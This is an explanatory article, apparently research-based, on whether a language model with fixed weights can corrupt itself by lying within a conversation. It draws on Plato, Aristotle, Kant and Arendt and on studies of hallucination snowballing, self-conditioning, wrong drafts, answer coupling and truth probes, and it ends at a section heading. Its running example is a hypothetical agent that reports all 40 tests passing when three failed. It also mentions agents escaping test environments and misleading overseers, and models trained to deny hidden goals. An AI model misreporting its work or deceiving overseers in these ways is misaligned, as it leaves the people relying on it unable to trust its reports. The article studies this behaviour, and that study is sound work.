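# Whether a language model with fixed weights can corrupt itself by lying within a conversation

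## What changes when a language model lies, and what would count as corruption?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which can also use tools to run commands and read files, and which report the results to the person who assigned the task. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, and using the model afterwards does not change it.

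Language models sometimes make false statements despite having good grounds to treat them as false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect such statements, cites recent incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments and tried to mislead the people overseeing them. Most discussion of such cases concerns the harm to whoever believes the statement, but an old idea in moral philosophy holds that lying damages the liar. It is not obvious whether this idea applies to a language model. Nothing a model writes in a conversation can change the weights set in training, but its own sentences become part of its input, so a false one can affect everything it writes afterwards. Whether that effect counts as corruption depends on how the model works and on what one means by the word.

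### How a model produces a conversation

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in larger models, that determine how it turns input into output. Training means adjusting these numbers. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use. Ordinary chat models are frozen, so their conversations do not change their weights.

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and from the second round on, the input includes the model's own output.

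The context is the text a model can read when it produces its next token. In a chat, it holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the output of any tools, and the model's own earlier messages, with markers that show the source of each. The context window is the maximum length of the context. Within one conversation, the context is the only place where anything can accumulate.

A mechanism called attention lets earlier text affect the next token. For the token it is working on, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q. For that token and each one before it, there are two more lists, a key k and a value v. The product of the query with a given key is a score for how much that token bears on the present one, and the model converts the scores into shares:

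aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the result is Σ aᵢvᵢ, a mixture of the tokens' values, each weighted by its share. A model does this many times in parallel and over dozens of layers, so no single set of shares explains an answer. But because the shares add up to 1, every sentence that enters the context takes some share away from the rest, though the amount may be negligible.

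The software stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them all in every round. This store is the nearest thing a model has to a memory of the conversation. In the standard design, a token's key and value depend only on the weights, that token and the tokens before it, so a false sentence adds new entries to the store without changing the earlier ones. Some newer models replace part of this machinery with a running summary of fixed size, which later text does overwrite. Pasting the same conversation, including its markers, into the same model produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding, whether or not the model wrote the sentences attributed to it.

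A new conversation starts without the text of the earlier one. Its context contains the developer's instructions and perhaps notes that a product has copied from earlier sessions. If no one has copied anything, the context contains no trace of an earlier lie.

### A false test report

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run the tests on a piece of software and report the result, and mentions that the release can go out today only if every test passes. Three of the 40 tests fail, but the agent reports that all 40 pass. Later in the same conversation, the programmer asks for a release note. The context now contains the test results, the agent's false report and the request for the note.

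1. At the request, it holds the developer's instructions and the programmer's message, including the remark about today's release.
2. After the test run, it also holds the command and the log, with 37 passes, 3 failures and the names of the failing tests.
3. Many models write a stretch of reasoning before they answer. If the agent notes there that three tests fail and that a clean result would let the release go ahead, this note stands in the context too.
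4. After the report, the context holds both the log and a sentence that contradicts it, the latter in the agent's own turn.
5. When the programmer asks for the release note, that request joins the rest, and the agent writes with the log and its own false report both before it.

The fifth step varies because it depends on the chat template, the program that lays out the conversation for the model, and templates differ in what they keep. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked agents follow-up questions in the middle of a job, the default templates of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 removed the reasoning from before earlier tool calls, while Kimi K3's kept it. If the template removes old reasoning, the passage where the agent noted the three test failures may be gone by the time it writes the release note, while the false report remains. On a long job the log can also disappear, for instance if the conversation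 outgrows the context window or the software replaces old tool output with a summary, leaving the false report as the only statement about the tests that the agent can read.

So the same lie can leave the agent in quite different positions, and none of these differences comes from the weights or from the lie.

### A lie or an error

The statement "All 40 tests pass" is false however the agent interpreted the log. It is a lie if the agent believed it was false and presented it as true, and an error if the agent did not believe it was false. An agent that writes a fake test report for a character in a novel is not lying to the novelist, because it does not present the report as true. This definition is difficult to apply to language models because it is controversial whether they believe anything.

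Hollinsworth and colleagues get around much of the controversy by defining something narrower than deception, which they call a knowing falsehood. A transcript contains one if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given the context up to that point. Intent to deceive plays no part in this, and misleading truths do not count. They allow any of three grounds for ascribing the belief:

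- The context contains clear evidence against the statement, such as a tool result.
- The context contains some pressure or incentive to make the statement, and with the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model very probably says the opposite.
- The model did well in a training process in which it could only do well by taking the opposite to be true.

The test report fully satisfies the first ground because the log is in the context, but relying on that alone would be a mistake.

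A model can misread a log that is in its context, and its false report is then an error rather than a lie. The second ground distinguishes the two. We can delete the remark about today's release, leave everything else in place, and ask how many tests fail. If the agent now answers "three", it had read the log correctly and said "none" because of the pressure. If it still answers "none", it probably misread the log and did not lie.

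Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also handle belief this way in *Did you lie?*, where they prompt models to lie about trivia. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of what it believed. They define a lie as a false statement made while believing it false, and require the model to know this in the same context where it makes the statement, so it is not enough by itself that the model would give the right answer in another conversation.

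They also point out that a false statement can look like a lie without being one. The model might sincerely adopt the falsehood, as can happen when the prompt assigns it a role. Or training might have taught it to produce certain words in response to certain questions, with nothing inside that corresponds to saying something false. The second possibility is a serious problem for research on lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained give clearer cases. One of them had learned that its user was female, and it used the feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. When asked directly whether the user was male or female,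 it noted in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it, and then denied it.

The wording of a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has it, so only that model is lying. Even with the reasoning removed, a classifier that read the models' internal activations told the two apart almost perfectly. This suggests that lying and honest denial can differ inside the model. The difference may not always be easy to find, though. Classifiers of this general kind did little better than chance in two cases out of three on the models trained by Cooney and colleagues.

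For an experiment, we can define what a model takes to be true as the answer it gives when nothing in the context pushes it towards another one. This is a modest notion of belief, but it can be tested both before and after a lie. An experimenter can ask the agent how many tests fail after it has read the log but before it reports, and ask again after the report, each time in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the original. If the answer changes from "three" to "none", what the agent takes to be true has changed. The neutral question has to remove the pressure that produced the lie but leave the lie in the context. Otherwise it measures only whether the agent is still under pressure.

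### Four accounts of what lying does to the liar

Philosophers who thought that liars damage themselves did not all mean the same kind of damage. In the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates separates falsehood in words from falsehood in the soul. Falsehood in the soul is being deceived there about how things are and holding on to the falsehood, which is what everybody would least accept. Falsehood in words is only "a copy of the affection in the soul", and it may be useful, as a medicine is, against enemies or to stop a friend who has gone mad from doing harm. A little earlier, Socrates asks whether any god or man would willingly make himself worse, and Adeimantus says that this is impossible.

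So a lie, for Plato, does not yet harm the person who tells it. Baima (2017) explains in *Republic 382A–D* that the liar knows the truth and only imitates someone who is ignorant of it. In a note, Shorey quotes Francis Bacon to the same effect, that the lie which does the hurt is the one that "sinketh in and settleth" in the mind. The agent that reports 40 passes but would still answer "three fail" to a neutral question has a falsehood only in its words.

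Even if the false count became a belief, it would not be the falsehood everyone hates, on Baima's reading of Plato. He argues that Plato means false beliefs about how to live and what to pursue, which are always harmful because they set a person at odds with himself, and that other false beliefs are harmful or harmless depending on circumstances. A mistaken number of failing tests belongs to the second kind, while "what matters in a report is that it lets the release go ahead" would belong to the first. Christopher Gill, whose view Baima rejects, takes falsehood in the soul to be a condition of the whole personality and not just of its beliefs. On either reading, Plato describes a kind of damage in the passage but does not explain how telling a lie would cause it.

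In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues and vices by acting, in the way that they learn to build or play the lyre, well or badly, by doing it. He writes that "dispositions arise out of similar activities". On this view, someone becomes a liar by telling lies until lying is characteristic of them, and one lie is not enough. In Book 4, where he discusses people who misrepresent themselves, Aristotle calls falsehood base in itself but says that a man is a boaster because of his purpose and settled state of character, not his capacity for falsehood. He also distinguishes the man who enjoys lying from the man who lies for reputation or gain. The agent concerned with today's release would belong to the second group, if to either.

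In the same chapter of Book 2, Aristotle writes that a stone falls by nature and can't be trained to rise, even by throwing it up ten thousand times. A habit can form only in something whose nature allows it. If a model is nothing more than its weights, it is like the stone, because ten thousand lies leave it exactly as it was. But a model's second answer can depend on its first as long as both are in the context, whereas throwing a stone once doesn't change how it falls the next time. The comparison therefore leaves open whether that dependence is a habit or only looks like one for the length of a conversation.

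Kant's account, unlike these, does not depend on consequences. In the "Doctrine of Virtue", the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with ethics, he classes lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself* lists honesty with other people among the things that, for Kant, one owes to oneself. *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being* (Bacin 2013), a commentary on the section, explains the reasoning. Kant sets aside the harm to others, since that would make lying a breach of a duty to them. He also sets aside the harm to the liar's own interests and reputation, on which earlier philosophers had based the duty, and calls it "a mere error in prudence". Nor does it matter to him whether the statement is false. A person who deliberately declares what he does not believe dishonours himself by the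 form of the act alone.

Kant writes in *Metaphysics of Morals* that a liar "makes himself a mere deceptive appearance of man, not man himself". On Bacin's reading, the liar presents a made-up identity, with an intention he does not have, because he could not declare the real one even to his own conscience. Kant distinguishes external lies from inner ones, and interpreters usually take the inner lie to be self-deception. Bacin argues instead that every lie, considered ethically, is an inner lie, because it makes the liar contemptible in his own eyes whatever others think of him.

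On this account, the wrong is complete when the agent writes "All 40 tests pass". It is equally serious whether the programmer catches the false claim at once or the release note repeats it, so measurements of later answers have no bearing on it. Whether a model can commit this wrong at all depends on whether it has a conscience or a dignity that it could offend against, and no test of the kind described above can show that.

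Hannah Arendt's *Truth and Politics* (1967) describes a liar who comes to believe his own lie. She retells an old story about a sentry in a medieval town who sounds the alarm to frighten the townspeople. They all rush to the walls, and the sentry is the last to get there. Arendt concludes that the more successful a liar is, the more likely he is to believe his own lies, because people rely on others to confirm what is real and it takes strength of character to hold on to something nobody else believes. She considers this worse than lying in cold blood, because a cold-blooded liar still knows the difference between truth and falsehood, so the truth survives at least in him.

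Here the damage is a false belief, as with Plato's falsehood in the soul, but Arendt explains that a lie leads to it through the audience, whose belief persuades the liar. A chat model has an audience too. If the programmer replies that it is good to hear the tests are clean, and starts planning the release, those words enter the context next to the false report, and the log is now one piece of evidence against several. The parallel is loose, because the sentry's neighbours move him as people who share a world with him, while the programmer's reply reaches the agent as more text. People can also come to believe their own inventions without any audience, by forgetting that they made them up.

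On three of the four accounts, all but Kant's, a lie corrupts the liar only if something about him is different afterwards. Plato and Arendt require that he go on holding a false belief, if only long enough to act on it. Aristotle requires the most, a settled disposition that shows itself on new occasions.

### Four conditions for self-corruption

Self-corruption, in a sense drawn from Plato, Aristotle and Arendt, is a change for the worse in a liar that is caused by his own lying and outlasts the occasion. For a language model with fixed weights, this definition gives four conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

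To count as corruption, the change has to be for the worse. Every sentence changes the context, so it proves little that an agent writes differently after a lie. Plato and Arendt focus on what the agent takes to be true, which the neutral question measures. Aristotle focuses on what the agent does, for example whether it is now readier to misreport the results of some other job. Either can change without the other, and a change in behaviour is easy to mistake for a change in belief. Suppose the release note states that the software passed all its tests. The agent may have lost track of what the log shows, or it may still know and be keeping up its story. Cooney and colleagues designed half of their lie-inducing prompts to produce the second behaviour, by instructing the model to stand by the lie when challenged. When a model does so, its consistency is no evidence that it has come to believe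 the falsehood.

For a model to corrupt itself by lying, the lie must cause the corruption and the model must have told the lie itself. Testing this requires comparing the same conversation with an honest report, with an honest mistake, and with a false report from somebody else. The comparisons matter because researchers often write the false sentence themselves. They may insert words into the model's own turn (a forced answer) or present a dialogue from elsewhere as the model's own past (a replayed conversation). Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 conversations as training data, and none of the models they examined had generated more than 3% of them. That is a sensible way to train a detector, but a model that goes wrong after reading a false sentence someone else wrote into its turn has not corrupted itself, even if the keys and values are the same as if it had written the sentence.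 Kant's account, which is otherwise not relevant here, supports the same restriction, because it locates the wrong of a lie in the relation between the speaker's words and his own belief, and a forced answer lacks that relation.

To count as self-corruption, a lie has to change the liar. A clerk who enters a false figure in a ledger has changed the ledger. If he later consults it and gets a sum wrong, one can say that he misled himself, but it sounds strained to say that he became a worse clerk. A language model's context might be like the ledger, or it might be closer to the clerk's state of mind. Which comparison fits depends on whether "the model" means the weights alone or the weights together with what they are currently processing, and views on this differ.

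Finally, the change has to outlast the occasion of the lie. With people, we seldom need to specify when that occasion ends, because the same person continues from one conversation to the next. For a model, there are at least two possible endpoints, the end of the false report and the end of the conversation. A change that is still present when the programmer asks for the release note has outlasted the report, but it has not outlasted the conversation if it is gone in a fresh context. A disposition in Aristotle's sense would have to outlast more than the report. For corruption like that of Arendt's sentry, outlasting the report might be enough, since he believed his own alarm for one night at most. What ends the change also matters. The lie's effect was shallow if the agent answers "three" as soon as the programmer pastes in the log again, but not if it keeps insisting on 40 passes.

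## Do a model's own false statements make its later answers worse?

A false statement can corrupt a model only if it makes something worse, and the easiest thing to measure is the quality of the model's later answers. Since at least 2023, researchers have compared the answers a model gives when its history contains mistakes, either its own or ones they wrote in, with those it gives when the history is clean or empty. Mistakes in the history usually make the later answers worse. How much worse depends on the model, the task and whether the model reasons before it answers. Hardly any of the false statements in these experiments were lies.

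### Snowballing

Researchers call a false statement that a model makes up a hallucination. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied hallucinations that a model produces to support an earlier one. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. A third asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given university, and a third whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every other question was "no". To support a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to make a specific false claim that was easy to check, such as that a prime number had a particular factor.

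GPT-4 began 95.67% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. A model produces its first token in a single round of computation, and there are theoretical reasons to think that one round is not enough to test large numbers for primality or to trace routes through large networks. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. A wrong answer then stayed in the context as the model wrote its explanation. For example, after denying that 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685.

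Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about the false claims from its own explanations in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. In most cases, the model could recognize that the claim was false but had still made it after giving a wrong answer.

The comparison doesn't quite show that the earlier answer made the models say things they knew to be false. Checking a proposed factor is easier than finding one, and any factorisation offered to show that a prime is not prime must be false. The models could have withdrawn their answer instead, as GPT-4 did in a few cases. The claims were also not necessarily lies, because a model's answer in a new session does not show what it took to be true in the original one.

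The models made far fewer mistakes when they wrote their reasoning before their answer. When Zhang and colleagues prompted this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, an error in the reasoning still led to further claims that the model rejected when they were presented separately.

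Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can go wrong in a similar way. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six-turn conversations about an image. In the third turn, the user asks a question that assumes something false about the picture, and the next two questions build on that assumption. Between the first turn and the fifth, accuracy fell from 59.95% to 9.35% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 67.95% to 49.35% for GPT-5, while Kimi K2.5 stayed at 65%. Models of the same period therefore differ widely in how easily a false history misleads them. However, these figures don't measure how a model's own statements affect it, because the questions differ from turn to turn and the false assumption comes from the user.

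### Mistakes over a hundred turns

In a snowballing answer, one false statement needs another to support it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's errors also make its later answers worse in a task where no answer needs defending. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked them to keep a running total. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The list stays in the context throughout, so the model doesn't need to remember facts or make a plan.

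Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

Some of this is expected, because a small risk of error on each turn adds up. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the risk itself was growing by scoring each turn on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model says 60 when it should say 57, and the next word is worth −64, then −4 counts as correct, because 60 − 64 = −4. Accuracy by this measure would stay level if every turn carried the same risk, but it fell as the conversation went on.

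A toy example with invented numbers shows how much a growing risk can matter. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each turn. Over 100 turns it will make 1 mistake on average. Now suppose that the chance rises to 10% as soon as the model has made its first mistake, and stays there. The probability that no mistake has occurred before turn t is 0.99^(t−1), so the expected number of mistakes, with t running from 1 to 100, is

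Σ [0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) + 0.10 × (1 − 0.99^(t−1))] = 10 − 9 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 4.3

Under either assumption, about 37% of conversations contain no mistakes. The assumptions differ only in the other conversations, where the average rises from 1.6 mistakes to 6.8.

Models get worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, so a falling score alone doesn't show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Each history covered the same number of turns, so length cannot explain a difference in accuracy between a history full of mistakes and one with none.

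Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

Larger models lose much less accuracy as a conversation gets longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, which each have more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean. But their accuracy also dropped as mistakes were added to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including a series of mistakes.

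Training in reasoning did help. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which their developer trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was not enough, since the Gemma3 models still did worse after a history with mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the thinking models' results. Such training may lead a model to produce successful answers rather than likely continuations of the text. Or it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model starts each turn afresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

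By Sinha and colleagues' definition, a turn is correct only if the model makes the right change to its previous answer, so a model that ignores a wrong total and works out the true one gets the turn wrong. Reasoning models that never looked back at their earlier answers should therefore have failed whenever the last total was wrong, yet they scored well. If the scoring in this experiment credited the true total instead, part of the fall in the other models' scores may come only from adding correctly to a wrong total. Another result suggests that this does not explain the whole fall. Gemma3-12B did better when it could see only the last few turns, although its latest total, right or wrong, was still among them. But hiding the earlier turns also shortens the context, so this result does not isolate the effect of the mistakes.

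Keeping a running total is very different from what agents do. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for cases where an agent repeated a mistake or misjudged its progress because of what it had written earlier. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures in a simulated household, 33% of those on a simulated shopping site and 20% of those on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They warn that whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of judgement. Because they looked only at failures, the figures don't show how often an agent makes an early mistake and recovers.

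### Wrong drafts that the model has rejected

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that mistakes in the context also harm reasoning models, including Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so training in reasoning is not a complete cure. They gave 11 models difficult problems together with one or two failed solutions, which they call drafts, and told the models to check each draft, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. The drafts came from the three openly available models that did best on each set of problems, and the problems were ones that these models solved only some of the time.

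On competition mathematics, a wrong draft lowered the accuracy of most openly available models by 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with solving the same problems from scratch. Smaller models often lost more. The strongest models lost less, but some still became less accurate. GPT-5 fell from 91.07% to 84.82% on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. The extra text alone can't explain these drops, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy.

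The models may have failed to notice the mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. In one experiment, they stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. In the other, they looked only at the original runs in which the model itself had correctly declared the draft incorrect. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions on the HMMT 2025 problems.

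| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |

GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two downloadable OpenAI models, remained more than 20 points below its normal level even after it had called the draft incorrect. The larger one did worse with the warning label than without it. The other two models recovered fully when they had rejected the draft themselves, and Nemotron-32B did better than with no draft.

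The last column overstates how well the models do, because it leaves out the runs in which a model failed to spot the mistake, and these probably include many where the problem was too hard for it. The recoveries are therefore weak evidence that rejecting a draft undoes the harm. GPT-OSS-20B's result is stronger evidence that it doesn't, since the model did badly despite this advantage. But on an arithmetic puzzle, even GPT-OSS-20B did as well after rejecting a wrong draft as it did without one.

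The puzzle is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, as in (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. To compare two solutions, one can draw each as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join, and count the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to the draft than those they wrote from scratch. The prompt allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but their solutions stayed close to it even when Cheng and colleagues removed that permission. So a model can label a draft as wrong and still follow much of its structure.

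Several differences between the two studies could explain why Qwen3's thinking mode protected it from wrong totals but not from wrong drafts. Sinha and colleagues' histories contained only numbers, and a model could get the next turn right without examining the earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues gave the model complete solutions to hard problems and told it to go through them step by step. Reasoning may protect a model mainly when it doesn't have to work through the earlier mistakes. The drafts also came in the user's message, not the model's own turn, so a model had no reason to treat them as its own work, even when it had written them.

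One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a model harming itself. They had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, then repeatedly asked it to improve its own latest solution. Its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds. When they instead had it solve each problem many times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. The decline here came from feeding the model's own output back to it, because they had neither selected the first solutions for being wrong nor altered them.

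Cheng and colleagues also tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to disregard wrong drafts, using examples in which a model rejects a wrong draft and starts again without referring to it. The training raised its accuracy on HMMT 2025 with a wrong draft in context by about 7 points, but accuracy remained far below its level without a draft. The trained model also used correct drafts less well. This suggests that the harm comes from a useful tendency to build on what is already in the context, including mistakes.

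### How one "Yes" affects the next answer

These experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, also looked at what happens inside the model. He wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of four kinds of subject, such as activities and foods. The questions about chess, for example, include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Asking each question after each of the other five gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 pairs across 120 subjects.

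For each pair, Armstrong asked the first question, wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn as a forced answer, and asked the second question. He measured how far the model leaned towards "Yes" by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The coupling of the two questions is the difference that the forced answer makes:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

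ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, and a₁ is the forced answer to the first. Suppose a model is forced to answer "Yes" when asked whether chess is a sport, and then has a 70% probability of saying that chess is physically demanding. After a forced "No", the probability is 50%. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the coupling is about 0.85. A coupling of zero would mean that the first answer made no difference to the second. The two conversations are identical except for one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

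Armstrong tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion weights. In 21 of them, the forced answer changed the probability of "Yes" on the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

Armstrong examined the model's internal activations to find out how the first answer has this effect. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each question, Armstrong found the direction of the line between the point for a forced "Yes" and the point for a forced "No". The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more strongly positive their coupling tended to be.

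He then averaged the directions over all the questions to get one direction for each model. To stop the model from using it, he replaced each token's position along this direction with a fixed average value over a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while doing the same with a random direction left at least 75% in the models where he tried this. So most of the effect of one answer on the next depends on a single direction in each model, which is the same for questions about chess and questions about politicians.

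Armstrong concludes that this direction carries part of a model's general inclination to say yes or no, so it may not be purely a record of what the model has said. Removing it changed how some models answered single questions, where there was no earlier answer to be consistent with. In the version of the experiment that did the least damage to the models' other abilities, Qwen3-1.7B still switched between "Yes" and "No" on 40% of these questions.

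One "Yes" also doesn't necessarily lead to another. In 15 of the 19 models that had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Armstrong also artificially pushed the models along the shared direction, from "No" towards "Yes", and recorded how the second answer moved. It moved towards "No" for 0 to 21% of the questions in three models without instruction tuning, 14 to 49% in the instruction-tuned versions of those models, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

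Some of these opposite movements make sense, since someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because the same words in the model's own turn had opposite effects depending on the role it had been given. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, 12% of the pairs had a positive coupling. Under ordinary helpful-assistant instructions, 81% did.

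Armstrong measured whether the second answer changed, not whether it got worse, and many of his questions have no settled answer, so coupling should not be treated as damage. Any speaker who tries to be consistent would show some coupling. His experiment suggests one way a false answer could affect later ones, but he tested only single-word answers that he had inserted, in models that did not reason first.

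### Why would one false statement lead to others?

Training may have taught models to continue a text consistently. A text that begins with a denial that 9677 is prime usually continues with a factor, and seldom with a retraction. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits their results, in which the later falsehood supports the earlier one. It fits the running totals less well. If a model gives a total of 60 instead of 57, staying consistent means adding the next number to 60 correctly, so consistency doesn't explain a mistake in that addition.

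A model might instead use its context as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. It learned from both careful and careless writers, and a writer who has already made mistakes is more likely to make others. Suppose, to take another toy example, that 95% of writers make a mistake in 1% of their lines and the remaining 5% make one in 30% of their lines. The chance of a mistake in the first line is about 2.5%. If that line contains a mistake, the chance that the writer is careless rises from 5% to 61%, and the chance of a mistake in the next line rises to about 19%. Ten correct lines in a row would then bring both chances roughly back to where they started.

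A model that worked like this would make more mistakes after a history full of mistakes, even if its later answers didn't need to agree with the earlier ones, and Sinha and colleagues found this pattern. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide some further support in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define traits such as truthfulness by behaviour alone, and call a trait reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in the same interaction. Truthfulness was reflective in some contexts and stayed roughly constant in others. If a lie can be evidence about the writer, as a mistake can, one lie could make a model more likely to lie about unrelated matters.

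Models may also copy their earlier text. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of puzzle solutions is direct evidence for this, and it helps explain how a rejected draft can still do harm, since a model can discard the answer and keep most of the method. But copying doesn't explain new mistakes in a running total well, because the right answer at each turn is a new number that the model can't copy from an old wrong total.

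These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different tasks. They also predict different behavior from the agent that reported 40 passes when three tests had failed. If the agent tends to stay consistent with its earlier statements, the release note will repeat the false claim, but the agent may still report the next project's tests correctly. If it treats the false report as a sign of what sort of agent is writing, its reports on other projects should get worse too. If it copies earlier text, it could write "All 40 tests pass" again about a test run it has not looked at.

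The experiments resemble this case in one respect, because the correct information was still available to the models. The agent can still read the log, just as Sinha and colleagues' models could read the list of words and numbers throughout and Zhang and colleagues' models could read the list of flights. Access to that information did not prevent further mistakes in the experiments.

But most of the false statements in this research were errors or forced answers, not lies. Zhang and colleagues' models guessed wrongly. Sinha and colleagues wrote the mistaken totals into the history, and Armstrong inserted the answers whose effects he measured. Cheng and colleagues mostly used honest failures, many of them by other models. An agent that lies about the count has read the log correctly, so unlike a model that guessed, it has a true count to return to. It also had a reason to lie, and if the release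 still depends on the tests, it still has that reason when the programmer asks for the release note. That reason could then explain a false release note, which the agent might have written even if it had never made the earlier report.

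## Does the model come to represent its false statements as true?

A release note that repeats the false test count doesn't show whether the agent now believes the count or is repeating it only to stay consistent. So researchers have looked inside models for a signal of what they represent as true, and checked whether it changes after the model says something false. The signal reverses in some experiments and hardly changes in others. The results differ partly because a signal that tracks truth in one setting can track something else in another.

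### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. To fit one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer and one token, often the last. Logistic regression then finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates the true statements from the false ones. The probe's score for a new statement is

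φ = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is the direction and b is a constant. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The score is also the log-odds of "true", so a score of 2 means that the probe puts the probability of truth at 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

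A probe's layer affects what it detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes in early layers mostly respond to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that classifies affirmative sentences correctly and negated ones incorrectly accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth. A direction that works for both kinds of sentence accounted for only about 10%, though it became dominant in the middle layers. A test using only affirmative sentences would not distinguish the two directions, because both would pass it. The same problem can arise with any property that correlates with truth in the fitting data but not elsewhere.

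### Conversations that reverse the probe

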